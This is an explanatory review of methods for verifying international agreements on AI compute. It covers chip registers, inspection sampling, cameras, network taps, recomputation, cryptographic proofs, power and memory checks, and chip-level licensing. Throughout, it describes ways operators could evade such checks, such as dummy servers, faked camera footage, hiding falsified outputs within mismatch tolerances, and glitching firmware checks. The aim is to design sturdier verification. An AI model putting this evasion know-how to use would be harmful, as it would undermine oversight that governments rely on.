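Nobody can check these estimates against a track record, because no group has yet predicted when an AI verification tool would reach a given stage and then seen that date arrive. They are judgments by people who know the engineering well but may not be good at predicting how long it will take.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as hardware security and international relations, asking them to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrow technical questions. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what might go wrong than about when the tools will be ready. The paper by Baker and colleagues had not gone through formal peer review. The Oxford report's 27 authors did not have to agree with every claim in it, so they cannot all be counted as endorsing its estimate of "a few years".

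The people behind the estimates also overlap. Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports, and Harack gave Baker's team feedback on theirs. Gabriel Kulp, Baker's co-author, attended the Berkeley workshop, as did Cankaya, whose draft protocol the forum post relies on. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it does not make any of the estimates wrong. But if they all understate the same difficulty, their agreement would not reveal it.

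History suggests longer periods. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on its test-ban work. Much of that time went on waiting for governments to want a treaty, so it is a poor guide to how fast a well-funded program could move. It is more useful for estimating how long the whole process can take when political will comes and goes, which "a few years of serious effort" leaves out.

The hostile test is the hardest stage to schedule. A team can estimate how long it will take to build a prototype or install ten thousand devices, but it cannot know how many flaws the attackers will find or how many redesigns those flaws will require. IFP proposes a competition in which teams would install verification tools on small clusters, make mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that someone else had cheated. The competition would give forecasters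 their first data on how often the tools fail and how long they take to repair.

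## Declarations and data-center inspections

Declarations and inspections are the tools governments could use soonest, because counting chips in a building needs no new technology. Nobody has run such a regime for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of one and covers most of the steps from defining a site to surprise visits.

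### Which chips and sites count

The draft applies to any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to one group if they share a building, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. An owner below the threshold could still break the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but even 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that level. Few individuals own that many.

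Each state would have to bring every cluster above the threshold into facilities it declares. A large data center could stay where it is and keep its owner. Small clusters might have to move into a bigger building, where their owners would use them remotely.

The low threshold leaves many sites to find and visit. Scher and colleagues therefore mention a staged version, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the rules in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty. They warn that staging would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

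### The register

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would hand over a register listing the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections of its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving any chips, it would give 14 days' notice, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so an owner could not hide working chips by declaring them broken.

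Governments don't have this information today. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say they know of no central record of the millions of AI chips that already exist. New chips would be easier to register because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

The closest thing to a register is the data the US government collects for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces those controls, knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer but generally not how many are in the buyer's data center now, because its ordinary record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes one exception, a program for pre-approved data centers whose operators must keep such logs and report twice a year. Treaty negotiators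 could start from that reporting format.

### The baseline visit

A baseline visit checks the first register against the building. Avellar and Grunewald describe an on-site inspection for export controls, and most of it would carry over to a treaty:

1. The operator sends the inspectors an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records, and the names of the staff who will meet them.
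2. The inspectors confirm who those people are and walk through the site. Baker and colleagues would also have them look for hidden rooms.
3. The inspectors pick a random sample of chips, find each one and compare its serial number with the register.
4. They test whether the equipment works and examine the labels for tampering.
5. They photograph the chips, with the time and place recorded, and write a report listing any discrepancies.

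Sampling makes the third step manageable. Suppose a site declares 20,000 chips and 200 of them, or 1%, are missing or fake. The chance that a random sample of n chips includes none of the 200 is about 0.99ⁿ. With a sample of 300, inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At five minutes a chip, the work would take 25 hours, which a team could share.

The same sample is less likely to detect smaller violations. If only 100 chips were missing, it would include at least one of them 78% of the time, and inspectors would need to check about 600 chips to raise that to 95%. At a site with 100,000 chips, detecting a shortfall of 200 with 95% confidence takes a sample of about 1,500. Negotiators therefore have to agree on how many missing chips matter before anyone can say how long a visit takes. The sampling also works only if the operator does not know in advance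 which chips the inspectors will pick.

Sampling can also fail because the hardware is fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The indictment alleges that they set up dummy servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check credentials against a list they received beforehand and physically test the equipment. A stronger but slower check would be to switch on a sampled chip and have it identify itself with the secret key that its manufacturer built in.

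After counting the chips, inspectors would need a way to confirm that none had been moved. Nuclear inspectors use tamper-evident seals, each with its own identifier, and check them for damage at the next visit. Wasil and colleagues cite this practice as the best precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. Seals on server racks would hinder repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would need about 90 replacements a year, and someone would have to witness or document each broken seal.

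### Cameras and repeat visits

Cameras can monitor a data center between inspectors' visits. Scher and Thiergart would point them at the chips to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any, and they expect that inspectors would install their own cameras rather than rely on the operator's. Avellar and Grunewald would place each camera in view of another, so that one would record anyone tampering with the other. They also want each camera to hold a cryptographic certificate that ties the footage to that device, because an operator could otherwise send inspectors AI-generated video of a compliant data hall.

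The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works at roughly the scale that a regime for large AI sites would need. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But its tamper-proof cameras are not on general sale, so an AI inspectorate would have to commission them or use commercial models with weaker protection.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that monitoring data-center gates would take up to two years to set up, compared with less than one year for counting chips. A similar arrangement existed under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which let inspectors outside certain missile plants weigh departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and x-ray some of them. But a truckload of servers is harder to identify from its size and weight than a missile.

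Repeat visits would cost less if inspectors did not always have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking an owner to send chips chosen at random by serial number to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to spot a swapped label, and a treaty would need a neutral place to receive the chips.

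### Challenge visits

A challenge visit is a short-notice inspection of a site that another state finds suspicious. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such visits a year.

The 24 hours matter less for hardware than for software. An operator can delete a program in minutes, but would struggle to remove thousands of servers while foreign officials watch the gates. Challenge visits are therefore better suited to finding undeclared chips than to finding out what declared chips were doing the day before.

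A serious gap in the draft is that a challenge visit requires consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these visits, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it. Baker and colleagues report that even with that rule, no challenge inspection had taken place. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, but the procedure has not been tested in a real dispute.

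### Whether inspections could begin almost immediately

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in a summary that inspectors could count chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras "almost immediately with current technology". In the full report, Scher and Thiergart estimate under a year each for a chip registry and physical counts. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also from MIRI, see no technological hurdles to periodic inspections or continuous monitoring, but think that moving chips into declared sites would take significant effort.

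Other assessments agree, though some rely partly on MIRI's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection "currently deployable," citing Barnett and colleagues' rating, but adds that inspections are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald, who are not at MIRI, rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective, and include it among measures the United States could put in place in about a year. That estimate is for one government enforcing its own export rules, which is easier than two rivals inspecting each other.

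MIRI's claim is about technology, and it depends on inspectors having physical access. That access would require a closer and more detailed agreement between the governments, and several parts of that agreement do not exist yet.

Most data centers are private property, and a government cannot promise foreign inspectors entry unless its law lets it compel the owner to admit them. The United States passed its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, the year after the treaty entered into force. Congress would have to pass a similar law for data centers, preferably before inspections began.

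There is also no corps of inspectors. Inspectors would need to recognize current AI hardware, run the sampling and spot forged labels, and both governments would have to accept them. BIS has some of this experience, but its budget is small and its technology is outdated. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accrediting private auditors to share the work, but no accreditation system exists, and a rival government might not trust auditors approved by Washington.

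Rules for protecting secrets could take the longest to negotiate. Inspectors who walk through a data center learn how the developer has arranged its chips and network, even if they see no code. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. Scher and colleagues would allow inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence sites and use more automated monitoring there, but concede that states might see unequal treatment as unfair.

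### How long earlier regimes took

Arms control offers a way to estimate how long these gaps take to close. The table gives dates for four regimes. In the table, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) represents IAEA safeguards because it made inspections a general obligation for states without nuclear weapons.

| Regime | Signed | In force | First data exchange | First inspection | Signing to first inspection |
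|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | December 1987, with the treaty | July 1988 | 7 months |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | March 2011 | April 2011 | 12 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | May 1997 | June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
| IAEA safeguards under the NPT | July 1968 | March 1970 | From 1972, country by country | From 1972 | About 4 years |

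Inspections began within about two months of the first three treaties entering into force. Most of the delay came before that, and most of it was political. The INF Treaty had to be ratified in Washington and Moscow, and the United States used those months to set up an inspection agency and train its teams. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications. Some of that wait was planned, because the treaty could not enter into force until two years after it opened for signature, and a preparatory commission used the time to write procedures and recruit inspectors.

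Safeguards under the NPT took time to set up because each country had to conclude its own agreement with the IAEA, and governments first had to settle how much access a standard agreement would give. The agency had been inspecting individual reactors since the early 1960s, but it had no model for inspecting a country's whole nuclear program until thirteen years after its founding.

Politics can also delay a treaty after its procedures are ready. START I, the US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was ready for signature in 1991 but entered into force only in 1994, because the Soviet Union broke up and its nuclear-armed successor states had to agree on who would take on its obligations.

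New START moved quickly partly because it could build on earlier strategic treaties. Its verification system resembles theirs, as *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes, and both governments had inspectors who had worked under START I. The INF Treaty had no comparable system to draw on, but its negotiators exchanged lists of missiles and bases at signing, so inspectors knew what to look for.

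An AI agreement could reuse existing seals, camera designs and much of the existing inspection procedure, but it would have to create an inspectorate and a list of chips. If ratification took six months, as it did for the INF Treaty, and the register and the baseline round took 120 days each, inspectors would finish their first round about 14 months after signing. Exchanging registers at signing would cut that to about ten months. Both figures are best cases, because the INF Treaty's first inspection came after years of negotiation and its inspectors counted missiles, which are far easier to recognize than AI chips.

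### The size of a baseline round

The work in a baseline round is the number of sites multiplied by the team size and the days per visit, including travel. There is no agreed count of AI sites in the United States and China, so the site counts below are assumptions. The team sizes are also assumptions. The last column assumes that the round must finish in 120 days and that each inspector can spend half of those days in the field.

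| Sites covered | Assumed number | Team | Days per site | Inspector-days | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 100 | 10 | 7 | 7,000 | 117 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 4 | 3 | 12,000 | 200 |
| Small, down to 16 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 40,000 | 667 |

Covering only the very large sites would take a little over a hundred inspectors, which two governments could recruit and train during ratification. Covering all three groups would take nearly a thousand. The small sites account for two-thirds of the work even though each visit is short, and this is the strongest practical argument for the staged version of the draft. Moving small clusters into larger buildings would also reduce the work, but the moves would need supervision.

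The number and frequency of data-center inspections need not match those of older treaties. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, which would cover less than a fifth of the hundred largest data centers. It could work with so few because satellites could monitor silos and submarines between visits. Satellite images can show a data center but not how many chips it holds, so AI inspectors would have to rely more on cameras, seals and repeat visits.

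### What a correct count leaves open

Inspections of declared sites reveal little about sites missing from the register. The IAEA's early safeguards concentrated on declared facilities, and Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War.

Inspectors also cannot tell from a correct count what the chips compute. If they find all 20,000 chips that a company declared, with every seal intact, they know that none have been removed. But in the 90 days between updates of the register, 20,000 H100s running at their rated speed could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 150 times the threshold of the draft's ban. The chips would look the same to an inspector whether they had trained a forbidden model or answered customers' questions.

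Counting chips can show that no forbidden training run is taking place only where there are too few chips for one, or where inspectors keep the chips switched off. Scher and colleagues would have the chips kept off at any site whose use inspectors cannot verify, so the owner could not use them until verification became possible.

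## Checking what the chips are computing

If a company declares that it has 20,000 chips, all running one finished model for customers, inspectors have to do more than count the chips. They also have to check that the answers leaving the building come from the declared model and that the chips are doing nothing else. They can check the answers by running the model again and comparing the results. Checking that the chips are doing nothing else is much harder, because inspectors have to account for nearly all of the chips' time, memory or traffic.

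The company will not want to hand over the model either, but it can commit to the model in advance and let machines that both sides trust make the comparison, as in the Oxford team's scheme.

Much of the recent work concerns inference rather than training. An online commenter on Cankaya's draft thinks it makes sense to start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Inference is easier to repeat because the model stays the same between requests, while each step of training changes it.

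### Activity logs

An activity log is the operator's own record of what its chips did. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a detailed version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, in which a company would record every job in a database, with the hours of chip time it used, the kind of work, the user, the type of chip, the model and the data. The company would regularly publish the share of its computing power that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In an example disclosure from the blog version, 64% goes to research that makes AI more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% sits idle. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping such research at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI systems start improving their successors very rapidly.

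A log costs little to keep and need not reveal any model weights, but the party being checked writes it. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their proposal could not verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%.

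Inspectors need the log anyway, since it contains the claims that they test with physical evidence.

### Network taps

A network tap fitted to a cable copies the traffic passing through it. During training, thousands of chips constantly send each other updates to the weights, while chips running inference for customers mostly exchange text with the outside world. A tap that measures only the volume of traffic can therefore help inspectors tell training from inference. Inspectors could also cap the volume.

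In his post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer estimates how tight such a cap could be. He puts Google's stock in late 2025 at roughly 3 million H100-equivalents and its traffic at 480 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month. That is about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second for each server rack of about 100 H100-equivalents, so a cap of 100 kilobytes a second would not slow ordinary text inference. Under that cap, a 10-gigabyte training update would take 28 hours to send. Clymer thinks a training run near the frontier needs thousands of updates in sequence, and even 1,000 would take more than three years.

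He does not conclude that a cap would be enough. Developers already have training methods that need much less communication, and he expects they could probably work around the current prototypes. He also assumes that a government might keep about 5% of its chips at hidden sites, which would have no taps.

Taps can record content as well as volume. Recording everything would create a store of the operator's secrets, so a tap might keep only a short fingerprint of each packet, and inspectors could demand the originals of a few. The discussion of Cankaya's draft describes a variant in which the operator can't predict which link the inspectors will sample, or when. The most ambitious use of taps is to capture the data that chips exchange, including the code they run, and show from it that the cluster executed only the declared job. Baker and colleagues list that analysis as an unsolved research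 problem.

### Recomputing a sample

Recomputation turns the recorded traffic into a test of the declared model.

1. The company commits to a model and declares that its servers run only that.
2. Taps record the requests going into each server and the answers coming out.
3. Inspectors choose some of the recorded pairs at random, after the company can no longer change them.
4. A trusted cluster runs the declared model on the same requests.
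5. Software on that cluster compares the new answers with the recorded ones and reports how many differ.

The trusted cluster has to hold the real model, at least briefly. A reader of Clymer's post objected that this means sharing the weights with an adversary, and Clymer agreed that this was a big downside. One remedy under study would split a model into a small private part and a large part that is useless without it, so that inspectors could rerun the work without learning what the model does. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides physically secure, but say these still need to be built.

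Inspectors need to recompute only a small sample of answers. If 1% of the answers did not come from the declared model, recomputing 300 gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one, just as when inspectors check chips by serial number. The chance is nearly the same whether the 300 come from a million answers or a billion. To catch a false share of 0.1% with the same confidence, inspectors would need to recompute about 3,000, which a small cluster could still do easily.

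### Why a 1% mismatch rate spoils the sample

That calculation assumes that honest answers always match when inspectors rerun them, but some don't. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and small differences in hardware or in the order of operations can change the rounding and sometimes the model's next word. Clymer puts the mismatch that current prototypes cannot explain at about 1%.

Inspectors recompute 300 answers from each of two hypothetical operators. The honest operator's answers fail to match 1% of the time because of an equipment fault. The cheating operator's equipment has the same fault, and the operator also falsifies 1% of its answers.

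| | Honest operator | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mismatches | 3 | 6 |
| Chance of at least one mismatch | 95% | More than 99% |
| Chance of seven or more mismatches | 3% | 39% |

If one mismatch counts as a violation, inspectors accuse the honest operator 95% of the time. If they require seven mismatches, they rarely do so, but they miss the cheat 60% of the time.

In a larger sample of 3,000 answers, the honest operator would have about 30 mismatches and the cheat about 60, and inspectors could tell them apart almost every time. But they would have to know that the honest rate is 1% and not 0.5% or 2%, and it may vary with the chip, the software and the model. If the agreement tolerates mismatches up to 1%, up to 1% of answers could be false without breaking it, however large the sample. Clymer calculates that with a cap of 100 kilobytes a second per rack, a 1% tolerance leaves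 about one kilobyte a second unverified.

So useful progress would mean explaining the mismatches, or removing them by making the calculation repeat exactly. Baker and colleagues examine ways to control the variation. If engineers reduced unexplained mismatches to 0.01% of answers, inspectors who found no mismatches in about 30,000 answers could be 95% confident that no more than 0.01% of answers were false.

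### Proving each answer instead of repeating it

A cryptographic proof would avoid both the mismatches and the need for a cluster that holds the weights. In early November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, software that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. A checker needs the proof and a fingerprint of the model, but not the model itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Producing a proof took about 72 times as much work per GPU (the type of chip most AI data centers use) as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

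No company would prove every reply if the proofs took that much computation. It could prove a few random replies, chosen by the inspectors after the replies were recorded. Using the lower figure, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the computation.

Compatibility is a larger obstacle, because FlashProve works on a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers, while commercial services use ordinary rounded arithmetic. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies produced with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number model's preferred choice at every position. A company could use the whole-number version for its customers, but Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its services, and nobody maintains the published research code. The team also cannot promise that the paper,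 the formal proofs and the running code all agree.

*Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that proofs of where a reply came from "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". They would be only part of such a toolkit, because even a valid proof doesn't show what else the chips did that day.

### Power measurement

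A chip's power draw varies with the calculation it performs, so a sensor on the supply line gathers evidence without access to the company's software or network. Inspectors could use this evidence to recognize the kind of work the chip is doing or to estimate the amount.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, which appeared on November 23, 2026, tested a way to recognize whether a GPU is doing its declared work. The method compares the electric current feeding the GPU with a reference recording of that work and raises an alarm when the two diverge. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was doing prohibited training, and it raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

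One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but the rate matters at scale. If each of 20,000 chips had its own sensor, and each sensor gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 55,000 a day. They would have to ignore isolated alarms and act only on runs of alarms or on alarms from several chips at once, which would make the check somewhat less sensitive. The paper also found that the check can fail silently if the reference recording is corrupt. An operator who supplied the recording would control the test, so inspectors would need to make or audit it themselves.

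Power use gives only a rough estimate of how much computation chips are doing, because efficient code does more calculation with the same electricity and chips differ in efficiency. Baker and colleagues want researchers to predict the best achievable efficiency for a given job and cluster, along with its power signature. They also call for purpose-built sensors and tamper-proof enclosures around the servers.

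### Memory checks

A chip has to hold a model in its memory to run it, and a hidden training run needs memory too. Inspectors can exploit this by filling the memory with data they can recognize.

In the memory wipe Clymer describes, inspectors tell the chips to generate a large block of random-looking data from an agreed starting number and store it. They then ask randomly selected chips for pieces of the data and time the replies. Generating the data again takes longer than reading it from memory, so only a chip that has stored it can answer quickly. The inspectors can check the replies by computing the data themselves from the starting number. If the block fills nearly all the memory, there is little room for anything else. The operator then reloads the approved model.

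Wiping nearly all of the memory could still leave room for a small model. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes of memory, and a one-gigabyte model would occupy about 0.005% of that. To rule out such a model, the wipe would have to cover more than 99.99% of the memory. Clymer doubts that inspectors could reach that figure, partly because the hardware's internal software uses some memory that is hard to see from outside.

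A reader suggested a milder check that would confirm each chip holds the approved weights, which would leave too little memory for the intermediate values that training needs. Clymer accepted this as valid but set it aside because he wanted methods that do not require trusting existing hardware.

### Accounting for all the work

Recomputing answers reveals nothing about chips that produce no answers. To show that the servers did only the declared work, inspectors have to compare that work with the site's total capacity. Clymer calls this proof of work, or proof of memory when the comparison is with memory. After recomputing answers to confirm they are genuine, inspectors rerun some of the requests, measure the chip-hours or memory needed, scale that up to all the declared requests, and subtract the total from what the site could have supplied.

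The company that secretly switches its chips to other work at night might need 95% of them for customers' requests at noon and 60% at 3 a.m. The remaining 40% might be idle, or half of them might be training a forbidden model. Idle chips draw much less power than busy ones, so measuring power use would help to tell the difference. The operator could also switch spare chips off at night or give them work that the inspectors can check.

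The night-time gap is not unusual, even for an honest operator. Idle capacity alone was 7% in Larsen and Dean's example. The calculation also depends on knowing the least computation the declared requests could have needed, because an overestimate could hide undeclared work. Baker and colleagues discuss the related problem of accounting for operations that a cluster repeats. They also want better tests for code and data designed to mislead a partial rerun.

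### Clymer's lead times and targets

Clymer asked of each measure whether governments could implement it securely with one year of lead time.

| Measure | With one year of lead time? |
|---|---|
| Removing fast cables between racks | Yes |
| Limiting traffic per rack | Yes, to about 100 kilobytes a second |
| Recomputing outputs | Probably, but it is unclear whether the unexplained share can fall below 1% of traffic |
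| Memory wipes | Possibly impractical, because more than 99.99% of memory must be erased |
| Proof of work or memory | Probably practical, with many snags and no robust demonstration |

These are one person's judgments after about a week of research. They cover only the engineering, and two governments would need more time to accept each other's equipment.

A measure that engineers can install in a year might still not slow training. Clymer set three performance targets and thought that reaching any one of them would probably make training impractical with today's algorithms:

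- proof of work or memory that accounts for more than 95% of computation;
- memory wipes every few minutes;
- recomputation that cuts the unexplained share of output below 0.01%.

The 95% figure follows from his assumption about hidden chips. If a government can already conceal about 5% of its computing power elsewhere, accounting for the last 5% at declared sites gains little. The recomputation target requires a mismatch rate one-hundredth that of current prototypes.

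When he wrote the post, Clymer knew of no demonstration that reached any of the three targets, and he called it an open question whether governments could add such checks to existing data centers at short notice. In a later note, he wrote that after more thought and more conversations he considered it feasible to develop the measures quickly, and he expected prototypes of some of them within a few months. He singled out proof of memory and recomputation as probably workable.

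He expects only a limited slowdown from success. He guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that got around the checks, if they could do it at all. Since the checks might take a year to install, governments could have two years in total to prepare something sturdier, such as security functions inside the chips. If powerful AI systems are already designing new training methods by then, he sees no fundamental reason why the limits would hold.

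### The pilots

Engineers have begun to put some of these methods on real hardware, but the builders have published targets rather than results. Amodo says it is building a recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, a successor to the H100. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing recomputed answers with recorded ones. Amodo has separate projects on fingerprinting packets, analyzing power use, designing taps and wiping memory. It gives no target error rate for the rack. Amodo believes governments can verify rules on AI development, but it has an interest in that view because it builds the equipment.

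Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more fully specified test. Lucid, a startup, is installing two servers with eight H100s each in a government-funded research institute, where they will run real work. The equipment is meant to check claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run, and which model they have loaded. The operator signs a list of jobs in advance, and a monitoring computer inside the cluster compares the list with power readings and network statistics and issues a receipt. Unlike a system that records packets for recomputation, Lucid does not copy or keep the full traffic. The check on the loaded model relies on the chips' attestation, which has weaknesses.

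The host institute runs the attacks. It writes the test plan without letting Lucid review it, and both have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The attackers will try to fake power readings, forge attestations, tamper with the hardware and send data out unnoticed. Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of 10% or less against H100 benchmarks. It also aims to detect chips that someone has moved and traffic above the approved level, and to fix every serious vulnerability found during the test.

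A 10% error would be a useful first measurement, but it is twice the gap that Clymer's accounting target allows. If power were the only evidence, an operator could leave up to a tenth of the computation unexplained and still pass. Lucid intends to combine several kinds of evidence so that no single error decides the outcome. It also plans recomputation trials on its partners' clusters.

The project is due to take 18 months. If it began in the second half of 2026, the last results would arrive in the first half of 2028. Lucid says a design that survived would then be ready to be developed into a reference model, still some way from installation. In its own progress report, which Lucid summarizes, Amodo says the algorithms have advanced well but grades several of the surrounding tasks as not on track, including securing the recomputation servers, making sure technicians have installed the taps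 properly, and physical security. Hostile testing of recomputation had not started.

Interest in verification is growing faster than results. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed recomputation, power sensors and cryptographic proofs at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), organized by the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. On December 1, David (in Somerville), a forum user who says he is not an expert, reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), which he wrote with heavy use of AI agents. He recommended Tom Milton's October 23 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast as a better introduction. He judged the tools not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it, and that workload checks would let them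 restart.

Lucid acknowledges that its testbed is far from something a treaty could rely on. The testbed has sixteen chips in two servers, and nobody has worked out how to scale that to a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips. Lucid expects the hardest parts to be installing enough devices on the cables and proving that each one is where it should be.

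## Mechanisms built into the chips

Inspectors who attach devices to a data center's cables have to keep proving that no cable bypasses them. A monitoring function inside the chip avoids that problem, and it could record work that never leaves the building, such as a secret training run. But the chip belongs to the party being inspected, which can spend a year in a laboratory trying to break it. Some of the necessary parts already ship in commercial products, but most published estimates put a version that a rival government could rely on several years away.

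### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed-off part of a processor where a program can run without the machine's operator reading or changing it. Cloud companies offer TEEs so customers can process private data on the companies' computers. One version of the Oxford team's scheme would use Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which relies on a TEE.

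A TEE could support a treaty check in four steps.

1. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and publishes the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and data that the operator loads, and signs the fingerprint with its key. This signed statement is an attestation.
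4. The operator gives auditors a full log of the code and data, and they check it against the fingerprints.

Attestation could prove that a particular chip loaded a particular program. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are building records of this kind to show how a developer trained a model. Nvidia's H100 already has fused keys, signed firmware and attestation. It also has counters for operations and network traffic, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that engineers designed them for debugging and that an operator can access them through the firmware. As of April 2025, Nvidia's attestation did not cover jobs spread across several GPUs, as all large training runs are, but the company had suggested that its next generation would.

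*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the TEE in AMD's server processors, points out that attestation shows which code the operator loaded but not that the code is correct. A developer can also do the declared work inside the TEE and something else outside it. Petrie and Aarne therefore think that software of this kind could verify how an owner used the hardware but not prevent forbidden uses.

### Licenses a chip must renew

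A chip with a license mechanism slows down or stops unless an authority keeps renewing its permission to run. Under a RAND proposal called offline licensing, a GPU whose license expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, which keeps some processor features locked until the customer pays for them.

A license shows that the authority allowed a chip to run for a certain period, but by itself it proves very little about what the chip computed. It becomes useful when the authority renews it only after auditors have received evidence of compliance, because an owner who stops cooperating then cannot keep the chips running. An owner with a three-month license could ignore a new rule for up to three months, but weekly licenses would burden operators. The chips would not need an internet connection, since a one-way link could deliver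 licenses without letting any data out.

The quickest way to add licensing would be to update the firmware on existing chips. An attacker might get around it by disturbing the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept unauthorized code. James Petrie has proposed a more secure design, not used in any chip on sale, that would spread about 10,000 locks across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. At under 40,000 transistors each, the locks would together equal about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

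The political objection may be harder to answer. A government would be buying chips that a rival could disable by refusing to renew a license. Researchers have suggested requiring several governments to approve each decision, but nobody has built a prototype of that arrangement.

### A guarded processor that watches the chip

The most ambitious proposals are for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), set out in three linked reports that the UK research agency ARIA commissioned. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

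Guarantee processors could count the operations in a training run. The system's software would declare each calculation and the block of memory it would change. The guarantee processor would read parts of that memory and redo a random sample of the work. The guarantee processors on many chips would then combine their records into a map of the whole run and add up the operations. They would sign a statement such as "this model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP", without revealing the exact figure, the code or the weights. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a processor about 1/192 as powerful as an Nvidia Blackwell chip could do the checking.

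FlexHEG could also support the claim most important for enforcing a cap, that no model above the threshold has ever been trained on a given set of chips. It could not show what a result is for, because a chip that searches software for security flaws does the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

No complete FlexHEG device is on sale, though some of the components are. Amazon uses its own network cards as a security boundary in its servers. IBM and Private Machines sell sealed cryptographic modules rated level 4, the highest level under the FIPS 140 security standard. Open-source designs exist for small security processors, and one early FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use.

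### When the owner is the attacker

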